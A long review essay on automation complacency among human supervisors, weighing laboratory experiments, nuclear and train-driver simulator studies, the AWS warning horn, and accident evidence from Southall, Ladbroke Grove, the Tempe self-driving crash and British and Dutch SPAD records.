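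The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which would be +1 if every step up in automation improved performance and −1 if every step made it worse. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 for performance after a failure, across nine. Five of those nine results were in the predicted direction. The correlations measure the consistency of the pattern, not its size, because the method counted any statistically significant difference as one step and all other differences as ties.

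The trade-off looked much sharper, with correlations of +0.68 and −0.90, in six experiments that moved from automation that analyses information to automation that recommends or takes an action. If that result holds up, it matters for anyone who signs off a machine's recommendations, because a person who no longer chooses the action may lose track of the situation. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 rests on little data.

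In these comparisons, "failure" meant that the automation broke down completely, and the researchers then measured how well people did the task by hand. This tests whether people can take over, which is the problem Bainbridge described, but not how often they miss a wrong output from a machine that still appears to be working. The lumberjack effect is therefore only indirect evidence about complacency.

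### Nuclear operators in a realistic simulator

Most of the people in the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning counted only four experiments with participants who were not students, and one of those used military personnel working outside their speciality. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. They argued that designers of complex plants should not rely on a pattern drawn from tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

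They already had results from their own experiment with professionals, which *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) later reported in full. Licensed nuclear operating crews worked through realistic tasks in a full-plant simulator. They tested the plant's pressure relief system under four conditions, one manual and three with different degrees of automation provided by a computer system. During the test, a relief valve stuck open and the crew had to deal with it. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. The crews' workload and their handling of the failure did not change significantly.

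Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect. Their main objection was that the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. A computer that helps operators manage a fault, without failing itself, might well improve their performance. They argued that the procedure system should have broken down, suggested a wrong step or failed to report a critical state of the plant.

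This objection is strong for complacency, because a crew that copes with a stuck valve has not shown that it would notice a wrong instruction from the computer. Yet the person in charge cannot always tell a failure of the automation from a failure of the plant. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson reviewed three aviation events that do not fit a narrow definition of automation failure. The ETCS computer that works as designed but with a wrong braking rate is a similar case.

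Wickens and colleagues also questioned the experiment's measure of situation awareness, which compared operators' ratings of the importance of various plant measurements with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators reported more trouble staying involved as the automation increased, which agrees with the lumberjack prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because performance had not changed. The reports deserve some weight, though people can dislike an unfamiliar system that does them no harm.

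The study had only eight crews, so its failure to find an effect is hard to interpret. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that it may have had too little statistical power for response time and task performance. They reran the analysis with data from two more scenarios, which raised the power to 0.94, and again found no effect on either measure. They kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). The larger analysis deals fairly well with the objection about the small sample, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the procedure system itself had failed.

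Both sides made concessions. Wickens and colleagues called the shortage of real operators an obvious drawback of their meta-analysis and the lumberjack effect's relevance to complex workplaces an open issue. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the findings might support useful predictions for simple work settings, and remarked that leaving out the studies with non-students would presumably improve predictions for laboratory tasks. They still disagree, mostly about who has to prove what before engineers use the effect in design. Neither position helps much in predicting whether a train driver will miss a fault.

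More recent work has not settled the matter. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, set out to combine studies of partly automated cars because earlier findings were mixed. Some studies had found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on. Glances are a useful measure because they let researchers observe checking directly instead of inferring it from a missed fault. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, returned to nuclear procedures and studied workload and trust, which can change without affecting how many failures people catch.

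The commentary *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that researchers established the lumberjack effect with trained operators in bounded tasks. Generative AI automates all four stages at once for people with no such training, and the commentary leaves its effect on them as an open question. But students who have practised a simulation for an afternoon have had little training, so the gap between the laboratory and an office worker with a chatbot may be smaller than the word "trained" suggests. In other respects the gap is larger, because much of what people ask a chatbot for has no correct answer, whereas a gauge has a correct reading.

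### The first failure

In Parasuraman's experiment, the high-reliability automation missed 20 malfunctions in 100 minutes and the low-reliability automation missed 70. Participants soon had plenty of evidence that it could fail, whereas a driver may work for years without seeing the train protection equipment fail dangerously.

The difference matters because people often respond worse to a machine's first failure than to later ones. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. The first failure surprises people, and afterwards they know another is possible and check more. An average over 20 failures can hide the effect almost completely.

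Even a reasonable supervisor would show some of this effect. A supervisor who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees 998 correct decisions in a row, should estimate the failure rate at one in 1,000. A failure on the next decision doubles that estimate to about one in 500, whereas a tenth failure would raise it by only about 10%. In the square-root model of checking, a doubled failure rate shortens the best interval between checks by about 30%. A larger increase in checking after the first failure would suggest that the supervisor had trusted the automation too much before it, or was overreacting to it.

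An experimenter can study a first failure only once per participant. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman gave each participant one automation failure in a 30-minute session. More people caught it when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. This was true of a simple monitoring task and of a complex one that people did alongside other tasks, but people who did the complex task on its own performed equally well early and late. Monitoring can therefore get worse within half an hour, before any failure has taught people what to expect. The decline might come from growing trust or from the fatigue of attention that Mackworth measured, and the timing alone is not enough to tell which.

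The usual laboratory experiments include frequent failures, which probably make people more watchful than they would be at work, so these experiments may understate complacency in professionals. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it.

Other features of the laboratory have the opposite effect, making students likely to miss more than drivers would. A student who misses a gauge loses nothing, while a driver who misses a red signal may kill people and will face an investigation. Professionals also learn when their equipment tends to fail, for instance on a wet rail or after maintenance, and can watch more closely at those times. Experimenters usually schedule failures at random, so such knowledge doesn't help in the laboratory. A student's miss rate could therefore be too low or too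 high as an estimate of a driver's, and correcting it requires data from drivers.

Better experiments would need more crews and more time. If eight crews each met one unexpected failure and four of them missed it, the true miss rate could plausibly lie between 16% and 84%. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 crews, because each crew can supply only one first failure. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) stretched the wait for a single failure over three experimental sessions, which is long for a laboratory study but still less than a week's work for a train driver.

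## Simulator and field studies of train drivers

The ideal way to test whether train drivers become complacent, as people did in the laboratory, is to have the same drivers run the same route with and without automation, stage a few hazards or equipment faults, and count how many they miss. Most driver studies have done only part of this. One pilot study counted missed faults but did not vary the automation, while the studies of automatic driving mostly recorded fatigue, workload or opinions.

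### Silent magnets on a two-hour drive

*A pilot study of low workload in train drivers* (Robinson, Waters and colleagues, 2015) came closest to measuring complacency, although it was designed to study underload. The researchers worked for TRL, a British transport research company, and RSSB. Nine qualified drivers each completed two drives, on different days, in a train operator's training simulator. Each drive covered 47 miles without a station stop and took about two hours, because the researchers imposed a 30 mph limit throughout. On one of the drives, an experimenter asked 45 questions, one per mile, about the track, the instruments or possible emergencies.

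On each drive, the train passed people working near the track three times, and the driver was supposed to sound the horn. Four times it passed over an AWS magnet with no AWS sound in the cab. Near the end of the second drive, the train had a clear signal to go over a level crossing with its barriers still up. The researchers did not tell the drivers what to expect, but asked them to press a spare button for anything they would normally stop and report to the signaller.

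The drivers seem to have watched the track well but monitored the equipment badly. All nine noticed the open crossing and they missed only 4 of the 54 track workers, but they missed many of the silent magnets on both drives. Each drive had about 162 magnets, so AWS worked roughly 97.5% of the time, making it more reliable than the automation in Parasuraman's experiments.

This looks like complacency, but there are other explanations. The drivers ran on green signals, so the missing sound was the bell that confirms a clear signal, and a driver who could see the green light lost no information. A missing sound is also harder to notice than a person in bright clothing. Some drivers may have noticed the silence but not thought it worth pressing the button, which is normally used for hill starts. The study also had no group whose AWS varied in reliability, so it couldn't make the comparison that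 revealed complacency in Parasuraman's laboratory.

The questions raised the drivers' average workload rating from 45.6 to 57.1 on a standard scale, and their score for high arousal from 1.7 to 5.2. Sleepiness levelled off at 4.3 on a nine-point scale instead of 5.5, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The drivers caught no more of the events with the questions than without them, but with nine drivers, the study could easily have missed a useful effect. Even if the questions had turned five misses of a particular silent magnet into catches, and no catches into misses, an exact statistical test would have given p = 0.06.

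The questions would probably have seemed successful in a study that recorded only workload and sleepiness, which is a good reason for caution about the fatigue studies below. The drivers liked the questions in the simulator but did not want them on a real train. Robinson and colleagues had also considered projecting false red or yellow signals into the driver's view, an idea they took from sonar and airport screening, but dropped it because building it into the simulator would have taken too much work.

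### How quickly drivers see an obstacle

A GoA2 driver still has to watch for obstacles on the track. Cogan and colleagues measured how quickly 43 German drivers reacted to them in two simulators, one at the Technical University of Berlin (18 drivers) and one at the German Aerospace Center, DLR (25 drivers). Orange or brownish cubes with edges of 90 or 180 centimetres appeared 800 metres ahead, on or beside the track, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one.

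The drivers did this under three conditions. In one, they used ETCS with signals shown in the cab, and in another they used PZB, the German system that supervises trains at certain points along the line. In the third, they drove on sight at no more than 40 km/h, without signals showing that the track was clear.

Apparent size had the largest effect on reaction time. Drivers took more than four times as long to react to the cubes that looked smallest as to those that looked largest. Low contrast increased reaction time by 25%, and driving at 40 km/h instead of 100 km/h more than doubled it. Cogan and colleagues suggest that drivers react faster at higher speed because they look further ahead and objects grow faster in their view.

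A train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 550 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so if an obstacle becomes visible at 800 metres, the driver has nine seconds to react. At that speed with PZB, drivers typically took 7.8 seconds to react to the smallest, dullest cubes. From 160 km/h the train needs about 1,400 metres, so it would hit the obstacle even if the driver reacted at once.

The DLR drivers had an easier task than drivers on a real line. A real 90-centimetre cube 800 metres away spans about 3.9 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) of the driver's view. The simulated cube spanned 3.8 arcminutes in the Berlin simulator but 6.7 at DLR, where it looked about 1.7 times as wide as a real one.

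Cogan and colleagues expected drivers to react more slowly under ETCS than under PZB, because the cab display draws their eyes away from the track. Reactions were 7% faster under ETCS, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 21% faster to 9% slower. *When Something Is in the Way* (Wasle, Goralzik and colleagues, 2023) had already reported that the 25 DLR drivers had a median reaction time of 4.5 seconds under PZB and 1.9 under ETCS. However, the ETCS runs were faster and used a different route, which may be why the comparison is hard to interpret.

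Wasle and colleagues also had 70 people who were not train drivers watch videos of the same approaches online and press a button when a cube appeared. These viewers had no cab display to distract them, yet they took about 31% longer to respond on the PZB route, even after the researchers allowed for speed and the cubes' appearance. That route had more curves, buildings and vegetation, so the scenery could have hidden a disadvantage of ETCS.

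On-sight driving gave a clearer result, with reactions 47% faster than under PZB. This fits the idea that drivers watch the track more closely when no signal has shown that it is clear. But on-sight driving always came last, when the drivers already had plenty of practice at spotting cubes.

None of this tests for complacency directly. The drivers expected the cubes, knew they couldn't collide with them and drove by hand throughout. The researchers analysed how long drivers took to react, not how many cubes they missed. The drivers also stayed fairly alert by their own ratings and didn't have to decide whether a cube was dangerous. Their reaction times are probably closer to an attentive driver's best than to those on an ordinary shift.

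### One horn for many purposes

Drivers may stop thinking about a warning even when the equipment works perfectly. The risk is greater with the AWS horn because railways use it for several purposes, and often the driver only has to press the button. Suppose a driver hears 100 horns at signals and needs to brake after 70 of them. If the railway adds 100 horns for speed restrictions, and only 10 of those require braking because most trains are already slow enough, the share that requires braking falls from 70% to 40%. The driver still has to press the button every time, but has less reason to think about the warning.

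Several of the situations McLeod and colleagues examined follow this pattern. When trains bunch up behind an emergency speed restriction, drivers may cancel one horn after another while already moving slowly. At a confusing set of temporary restrictions, warnings can come too quickly for the driver to match each one to a sign, so the driver cancels them only to keep the brakes off. Across the twenty situations, the most common factors were the driver's expectations about the route, uncertainty over what a warning referred to, a disc that stood for more than one thing, and warnings that required no action.

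McLeod and colleagues assumed that each such factor raises the risk of a mistake and that more factors raise it further, but they did not estimate by how much. Their survey gives this some support. More than three-quarters of the 277 drivers had come across an AWS magnet they weren't expecting. About 16% had been confused about what a warning meant, and in about a third of the places where this happened, AWS was being used for something other than a signal. Of the drivers who admitted to cancelling a warning automatically, about a fifth did so at least monthly.

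Those extra uses made up only about 20% of the reasons drivers gave for automatic cancelling. Drivers also blamed the number of warnings, long runs under yellow signals, and personal factors. Many would consider the network less safe if AWS covered signals alone. McLeod and colleagues still concluded that extending AWS should be assumed to have made driver error more likely. That seems plausible, but it is based on drivers' recollections and reasoning about how mistakes happen. There was no comparison of SPAD rates on similar routes with and without the extra warnings. Even if the extra warnings cause some SPADs, they may prevent more accidents at speed restrictions.

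Two proposed remedies would leave the horn with fewer meanings. One was to lower speed limits in smaller steps, which would not need a warning. The other was to have TPWS enforce the limits without a horn.

An American simulator study, *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024), found no sign that engineers became less responsive to sounds they heard too often. Ozdemir and colleagues tested only a few engineers, and a short series of simulator sessions may not reproduce a habit that British drivers form over years. They recommended further observations on working locomotives.

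### Fatigue, workload and opinion

*Countering train driver fatigue in automatic train operation* (Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann, 2017) reports a two-hour simulator study of manual and automated driving with 26 drivers at DLR. The study recorded physiological signs of fatigue and the drivers' own ratings, and found that fatigue increased significantly over the session. Tired drivers probably miss more, but the study did not measure misses. Robinson's drivers also grew sleepier on their two-hour runs, but all of them saw the open level crossing.

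Human errors occurred in three of ten sessions in an American simulator study of cab automation, according to Trains' *FRA study sees issues with locomotive cab automation* (2022). That count alone is not enough to tell whether the automation made errors more likely.

The most recent European work, *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), covers the move from GoA1 to GoA2. The report, written for Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, presents a desktop analysis and a simulation, which provide very different kinds of evidence.

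For the desktop analysis, researchers observed crews on Sweden's Iron Ore Line, listed the driver's present tasks and used earlier literature to predict how GoA2 would change them. The researchers expect underload, complacency, loss of skill and slower reactions to system failures. Nobody drove at GoA2 for this analysis, and Dressler and colleagues say it still needs validation, for instance through expert workshops or field observations. The analysis cites Cogan and colleagues when discussing slower reactions at GoA2, but their obstacle experiment had no automatic driving. The analysis provides a reasonable list of risks to test, but no new evidence that drivers miss more hazards.

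In the simulation, seven Dutch drivers, thirteen traffic controllers and six network controllers worked with simulated traffic around Schiphol airport, first without ATO and then with it. With ATO, the drivers' average workload on a seven-point scale fell from 3.3 to 3.0 when trains were running late, and rose from 3.0 to 3.2 when a police operation and a faulty switch disrupted traffic. Only three to six drivers answered each time, so these small changes are weak evidence of an effect. The simulation didn't show the underload that the desktop analysis predicts, but a short session with observers nearby is unlikely to cause much boredom. Workload rose for the controllers, whose existing procedures didn't fit the new system.

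In the discussions afterwards, drivers named boredom, reduced attention and loss of skill as risks. A few wanted the display to show what the ATO would do next, such as when it would start braking, arguing that they would still be responsible for the train and might be blamed for the equipment's errors. The request is sensible, since a driver who doesn't know when the train should brake will be slow to notice that it hasn't. Drivers' average trust in automation barely changed, from 3.5 to 3.4 out of 5.

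The simulation was weak even as a study of workload. Participants all did the scenarios first without ATO and then with it, and they said the second round was easier because they already knew what would happen. The setup could not simulate an accident or similar emergency. Technical problems interrupted some runs, so the researchers did not analyse participants' performance.

A railway might try to detect fading attention under automation by monitoring the driver's eyes. In *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested two such systems for the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the American rail safety regulator. Nine passenger-train engineers drove a route designed to tire them in a full-size simulator. The route ran through darkness with no station stops, in two parts of about two hours each, and included eight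 speed restrictions and eight events to report, such as debris on the track. A single camera above the controls tracked every engineer's face and eyes, and five engineers also wore eye-tracking glasses.

The camera tracked head position well, with adequate quality for at least 85% of every session. But it tracked pupils poorly for more than half of each engineer's session, so its gaze estimates were unreliable. It also lost sight of the face when engineers shifted in their seats or stood up. They moved more as they tired, so the data got worse when they mattered most. The glasses slipped, and one engineer's pair lost track of the pupils for five minutes. Dunn and colleagues concluded that neither system could yet assess a driver reliably from minute to minute.

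More cameras might solve some of these problems, at a higher cost. The study evaluated the monitoring equipment and did not compare manual with automated driving.

### Justified reliance and over-reliance

In 1999, when American railways were planning positive train control (PTC), the Federal Railroad Administration was already worried about over-reliance. It asked whether crews would become less attentive and whether the effect on safety could be estimated. Sheridan, Gamst and Harvey (1999) answered in *"Reliance" and "Distraction" Effects in PTC Automation*, using existing research and knowledge of railway work rather than an experiment. Two of them were academics and the third came from the locomotive engineers' union.

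The paper treats most reliance as reasonable. People trust the roofs over their heads, for example, because they have neither the time nor the attention to worry about everything. Trust is excessive when the remaining risk doesn't justify it. For railways, the paper defines the "reliance effect" as depending on automation more than its designers or managers intend. This standard differs from the first because managers may intend too much reliance. A driver who follows their instructions could then be complacent without over-relying by the paper's definition.

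Sheridan and colleagues called reliance that a railway builds into the job "designed reliance", and graded it using a speed restriction as the example.

| Level | What the equipment does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Reads the written orders, discusses the restriction and slows the train |
| 1 | Sounds a warning | Keeps all its duties |
| 2 | Sounds a warning and enforces the limit | Keeps all its duties |
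| 3 | Handles most of the speed control | Monitors the equipment, with no written orders or required discussion |
| 4 | Controls the train as the preferred method | Drives by hand only in very limited circumstances |

They recommended level 2, in which the engineer drives and the equipment brakes only if the train exceeds its limits. ATP with manual driving is close to this, whereas a GoA2 driver is nearer to level 3 or 4. Their main reason was that engineers need constant practice to keep their skill at controlling a freight train. An American one may be more than a mile long, and its rear cars may take half a minute to begin releasing their brakes. Engineers also need to respond to things the equipment does not detect, such as a bystander waving to warn of a hazard.

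Sheridan and colleagues also wanted equipment failures to trigger a distinctive alarm and engineers to practise handling them in simulators. The Federal Railroad Administration has since similarly proposed that railroads test engineers' skills at driving without energy management systems, which reduce the need to work the throttle and brakes.

Sheridan and colleagues were also concerned that frequent or complicated interaction with the automation could distract the engineer from other duties. They thought partial automation might be worse than full automation in this respect, because engineers would keep all their existing displays and gain new ones. They recommended a moderate level of demand on the engineer but did not say how a railway could tell when it had reached that level. They also gave no estimate of the effect on safety.

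They did think that railway culture offered some protection against ignored warnings. In their view, engineers obey a stop signal even if they suspect a false alarm, because it may be real or may be one of the field tests that federal rules require. They gave no figures to support this. The British evidence on the AWS horn suggests that drivers may not obey every warning in this way.

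## What accidents and operating records show

Accident reports describe working drivers with long-standing habits who met real equipment failures without warning, conditions that no simulator study has reproduced. The broadest collection for railways is *Human-Factors and Automation-Related Accidents in the Railway Industry* (Ahmadi Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues, 2021), from the University of Alberta. It reviews thirteen accidents and near misses from 1996 to 2018 and lists driver complacency as one of the common causes. The researchers chose cases they considered notable and gave no rule for finding or selecting them. Several of the cases, including the two best-known British ones, support their conclusion less well than the paper's summary suggests.

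### Two collisions near Paddington

In September 1997 a high-speed train bound for London Paddington hit a freight train at Southall, killing seven people and injuring 139. The train's AWS was out of use after a fault, and its ATP equipment was switched off. The driver, who had been getting his bag ready for the end of the journey, passed caution signals without slowing and reacted only when the freight train came into view.

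Ahmadi Rad and colleagues write that the driver's complacency "was identified as the primary cause", a claim they took from an American study of locomotive engineers' work. Professor Uff's official inquiry did not make that finding. It blamed the driver's failure to respond to the signals, and also criticised the maintenance and the operating rules that let the train run without AWS.

This driver is unlikely to have trusted the AWS too much on that journey. With the AWS off, no bell rang at green signals either, so he had passed one silent magnet after another before he reached Southall. Years of driving with a horn may have weakened his habit of looking for signals without a prompt, which would be a real drawback of automation. But a driver who had never had a horn could also miss a signal while packing a bag.

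On 5 October 1999, a local train leaving Paddington passed signal SN109 at red at Ladbroke Grove and hit an incoming express almost head-on, killing 31 people and injuring more than 400. The local train's AWS was working and the driver had acknowledged its warnings, but the train had neither TPWS nor ATP to stop it. According to Railway Gazette, the train's operator had decided in 1998 not to fit automatic protection.

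*Ladbroke Grove account*, a post on a system safety mailing list, quotes Lord Cullen, who led the official inquiry, ruling out the idea that the driver knew the signal was red. The signal already had a reputation as a "black spot". Bridges and electrification equipment obscured it, and other drivers had passed it at red. Railway Gazette considered the unsafe track and signal layout, dating from 1989–92, the apparent root cause.

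Ahmadi Rad and colleagues summarise two published analyses that try to explain why the horn did not help. In one, the driver had met several caution signals in a row and was cancelling the horn out of habit. In the other, he attributed the horn to a speed restriction sign under a bridge, which is the mode error that McLeod and colleagues described.

Neither explanation involves a machine failure that the driver should have caught. He had also qualified only two weeks earlier, so he had had little time to become complacent after a long run of good service. The accident is strong evidence that a driver can acknowledge a warning without understanding the signal, and that one badly placed signal can mislead several drivers, but it is much weaker evidence about automation complacency.

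### Pedals, alerters and sleeping drivers

An unconfirmed account of a 1995 collision near Mataró, Spain, is sometimes cited as proof that a sleeping driver can satisfy a vigilance device. Railway News reports that a regional train passed several red signals and hit a freight train, killing seven people, while the weight of the sleeping driver's leg held down the pedal. The article cites no investigation, and no official source confirms the story. The article also says the driver had to press the pedal periodically, and a resting foot would not satisfy a pedal of that kind.

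A 2004 collision at Macdona, Texas, is stronger evidence for a similar point. A Union Pacific freight train passed a red signal and hit another train, releasing chlorine that killed two people in a nearby house. The conductor also died. Federal investigators found that the crew didn't try to stop, even when the other train came into view. Yet the engineer had been moving the throttle and sounding the horn, which kept resetting the alerter, the American name for a vigilance device. Ahmadi Rad and colleagues describe this as mental fatigue in someone awake enough to carry on by habit.

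The Macdona accident shows that an activity-based alerter can miss a dangerous loss of attention. But the cause was fatigue, and a tired engineer might have missed the signal just as easily without one.

### The test car in Tempe

The clearest official finding of automation complacency comes from a road accident. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, had video of the employee's face and a detailed log from the car. It published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

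The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, at a distance of about 350 feet. The software classed her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time the classification changed, it treated her as a new object with no past movement. It therefore never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then delayed braking for a second. Uber had designed in this delay to guard against false alarms and give the operator time to act. Uber had also designed the software not to brake at full force when this could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

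The operator was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. Her last glance down began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

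The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency as a contributing factor, and called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

This is stronger evidence than the railway cases because the video shows how often the operator checked the road, not only that she missed something. Looking away for a third of the trip was far too much at 45 mph in an experimental car, so she was complacent in the sense used here, whatever her reasons.

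It is less certain that the automation caused the operator's inattention, since people also look at phones in cars they drive themselves. Comparing her glances with those she made during manual driving would have helped. NTSB relied instead on published research, including the 1993 experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. NTSB's finding applies the laboratory evidence sensibly, but it should not count as independent confirmation of that evidence. NTSB also concluded from the research that operators are more likely to miss failures when the automation is better. In the 1993 experiments, however, the two groups whose automation had constant reliability did not differ significantly in this way.

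The operator would have learned little about the danger from experience. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. If a crash like this happens once in 50,000 runs, an operator who never looked up would have a 99.85% chance of completing 73 runs without one. The software may have failed much more often than once in 50,000 runs, because the crash count leaves out failures that operators corrected.

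Uber had removed other safeguards. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one, and supervisors rarely watched the video from inside the cars. It had also disabled the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The standard emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A second automatic system would probably have saved her even with an operator who wasn't watching.

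### What recurs across the railway cases

The thirteen cases in the Alberta review fall into several groups, and only some of them look like complacency.

| What happened | Cases | Bearing on complacency |
|---|---|---|
| The driver acknowledged a correct warning and carried on | Ladbroke Grove 1999, South Korea 2014, Queensland 2018 | Habitual response to equipment that worked |
| The equipment gave no warning, or wrongly showed that all was well | Southall 1997, Washington 2009, Wenzhou 2011, Cambrian Coast 2017, Singapore 2017 | Possible where staff had another way to check |
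| Staff missed a signal or indicator beside the track | Macdona 2004, West India Quay 2009, Llanbadarn 2011 | Fatigue or a busy moment explains at least two |
| A controller dismissed a correct warning after many false ones | Haft-Khan, Iran, 2016 | Too little trust |
| Automatic braking did not suit an icy track | Shady Grove, near Washington, 1996 | The driver had asked to switch it off |

The most consistent finding is that drivers acknowledge warnings out of habit. In Queensland, a passenger train passed a red signal and nearly hit another train. Australian investigators concluded that the driver had almost certainly acknowledged the AWS horn automatically, without checking the signal. In South Korea, a driver's acknowledgement stopped the safety equipment from applying the brakes, and two trains collided. Ahmadi Rad and colleagues conclude that automatic brakes should respond to the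 unsafe situation itself, not to the driver's failure to press a button. TPWS and ATP already work this way. These cases support the British survey of drivers who cancelled the horn without thinking, because they show the same habit preceding a collision or near miss.

The Singapore collision is probably the best railway example of too much trust. The signalling equipment lost track of a stopped train and signalled to the train behind it that the line was clear. The dispatcher and the stopped train's driver both assumed that the equipment's commands were correct. On the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, a computer lost its record of temporary speed limits during an overnight restart, but the signallers' screen still showed them as loaded. A train then approached a level crossing at 50 mph when the limit was 19 mph. Checking the screen more often could not have helped, because it showed nothing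 wrong.

At Haft-Khan, by contrast, the staff trusted their equipment too little. The train control system had reported about 2,000 errors since its launch in March 2014, or two to three a day. When it showed that the track ahead was occupied, a controller who had just come on shift took this for another fault and let a driver switch the protection off. The train hit a stationary one at 132 km/h, and 47 people died. A railway that wants its staff to doubt their equipment more also has to make sure they act on its correct warnings.

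Ahmadi Rad and colleagues name four accidents in which over-reliance and complacency were significant factors: Shady Grove, Southall, Washington and Ladbroke Grove. Their own accounts of the accidents hardly fit this claim. At Shady Grove, a metro driver asked permission to turn off the automatic speed control on a snowy day. The railway refused, and the train slid into a stationary one, so if anyone relied too much on the automation, it was management. In the Washington collision of 2009, a faulty track circuit, which uses the rails to detect trains, failed to register a stopped train. The driver of the train behind applied the emergency brake on seeing the stopped train, but too late. Federal investigators added that staff could not have been expected to know of the danger, because the system routinely produced so many alarms.

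One problem is that the review defines complacency as a driver's inability to perform as well without a system as before its introduction, which describes lost skill rather than a lack of checking. The review also makes simple mistakes, such as listing London's West India Quay among the American accidents. It is a useful catalogue of ways people and train automation fail together, but it cannot show how often complacency is the cause.

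### The whole record

In *Silent strain, visible risk*, an analysis for RSSB, Monk notes that the 300 or so SPADs a year on the British main line rarely lead to serious incidents. She also examined the causes that train operators have entered in a national reporting system since 2021. Of 689 recorded events, 29% had at least one cause related to fatigue, health or wellbeing. Many of these concerned mental or emotional health, and drivers had often not told their managers about the problem beforehand.

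The 689 events are only slightly more than two years' SPADs at the usual rate, so operators have evidently not entered causes for every SPAD. Still, the figures suggest an explanation other than complacency in many cases. A grieving or exhausted driver who cancels a horn and passes a red signal may look exactly like one who trusts the equipment too much.

SPADs are also rare for individual drivers. *To Beep or Not to Beep* (van der Weide, Schreibers and Weeda, 2022) puts the average in the Netherlands at one every 10 to 15 years. If a driver meets ten red signals a shift and works 200 shifts a year, that is one SPAD for every 20,000 to 30,000 red signals. Students in Parasuraman's laboratory missed about two-thirds of the automation failures when reliability was constant. The comparison is loose, because a driver expects red signals and a student had to spot a fault on a neglected gauge.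 But drivers who had generally stopped paying attention to signals could not have so few SPADs.

The Dutch figures also show where drivers might rely on protection equipment. The most common Dutch system makes sure a driver slows to 40 km/h after a yellow signal, or at least starts to brake, but it does not enforce the stop at the red. About 200 SPADs a year happen in this gap. To cover part of it, engineers developed a warning system called ORBIT, which uses satellite positioning and mobile radio and covers about 6,000 of the country's 11,700 signals. Van der Weide and colleagues worried that if ORBIT were very reliable, drivers might wait for its warning before braking, which would be dangerous at the signals it does not cover. They had only anecdotal evidence that drivers already rely on the older system.

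Protection systems appear to have made railways much safer, however drivers respond to them. Young (2019), in *Railway automation*, credits TPWS with removing much of the risk from SPADs, although he gives no figure. His account agrees with the fall in SPAD risk that ORR reports.

TPWS does not account for all of the improvement. Turner (2024), in *Ladbroke Grove 25 years was era defining event*, describes how Britain also rewrote its safety standards after the accident and set up separate bodies for standards and accident investigation. No comparable part of the network went without these changes, so it remains uncertain how much of the improvement was due to TPWS.

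If TPWS prevents 70% of the collisions that would otherwise follow from SPADs, a rough calculation suggests that complacency would have to more than triple the number of dangerous SPADs to bring collisions back to their old level. Serious SPADs have become less common. Some drivers may well be less careful because they know TPWS will brake for them, but the risk this adds must be much smaller than the risk TPWS removes.

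TPWS may also cause less complacency than other automation because it does none of the driving. Young similarly advises designers that a protection system that works in the background can safely overrule the driver, but that the human should usually be able to overrule equipment that takes over control. The good record of TPWS therefore doesn't show that GoA2, where the equipment drives and the human watches, would be equally safe.

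### Why accident files cannot give a rate

Complacency normally appears in accident files only when a machine fails, the person supervising it misses the failure and something bad follows. Suppose equipment fails dangerously 1,000 times, drivers catch 990 of the failures, and two of the ten they miss end in collisions. The true miss rate is 1%, but both accident reports will show that the driver missed the failure. If drivers had missed 900 of the 1,000, there would be more reports, but they would look the same. Even a complete archive of accidents would have this problem.

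Knowing the outcome also affects how investigators describe the person involved. On her first loop of the test route that evening, the operator in Tempe looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the car later hit the pedestrian. Nothing happened, and without the crash probably nobody would have watched the recording. Her behaviour was at least as careless then as on the second loop, when she looked down for five seconds.

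The same bias makes careful people look careless. Even a driver who checks at the best rate will miss some failures, so investigators who infer complacency from a miss alone are assuming their conclusion. They also need evidence of how the driver behaved on ordinary trips.

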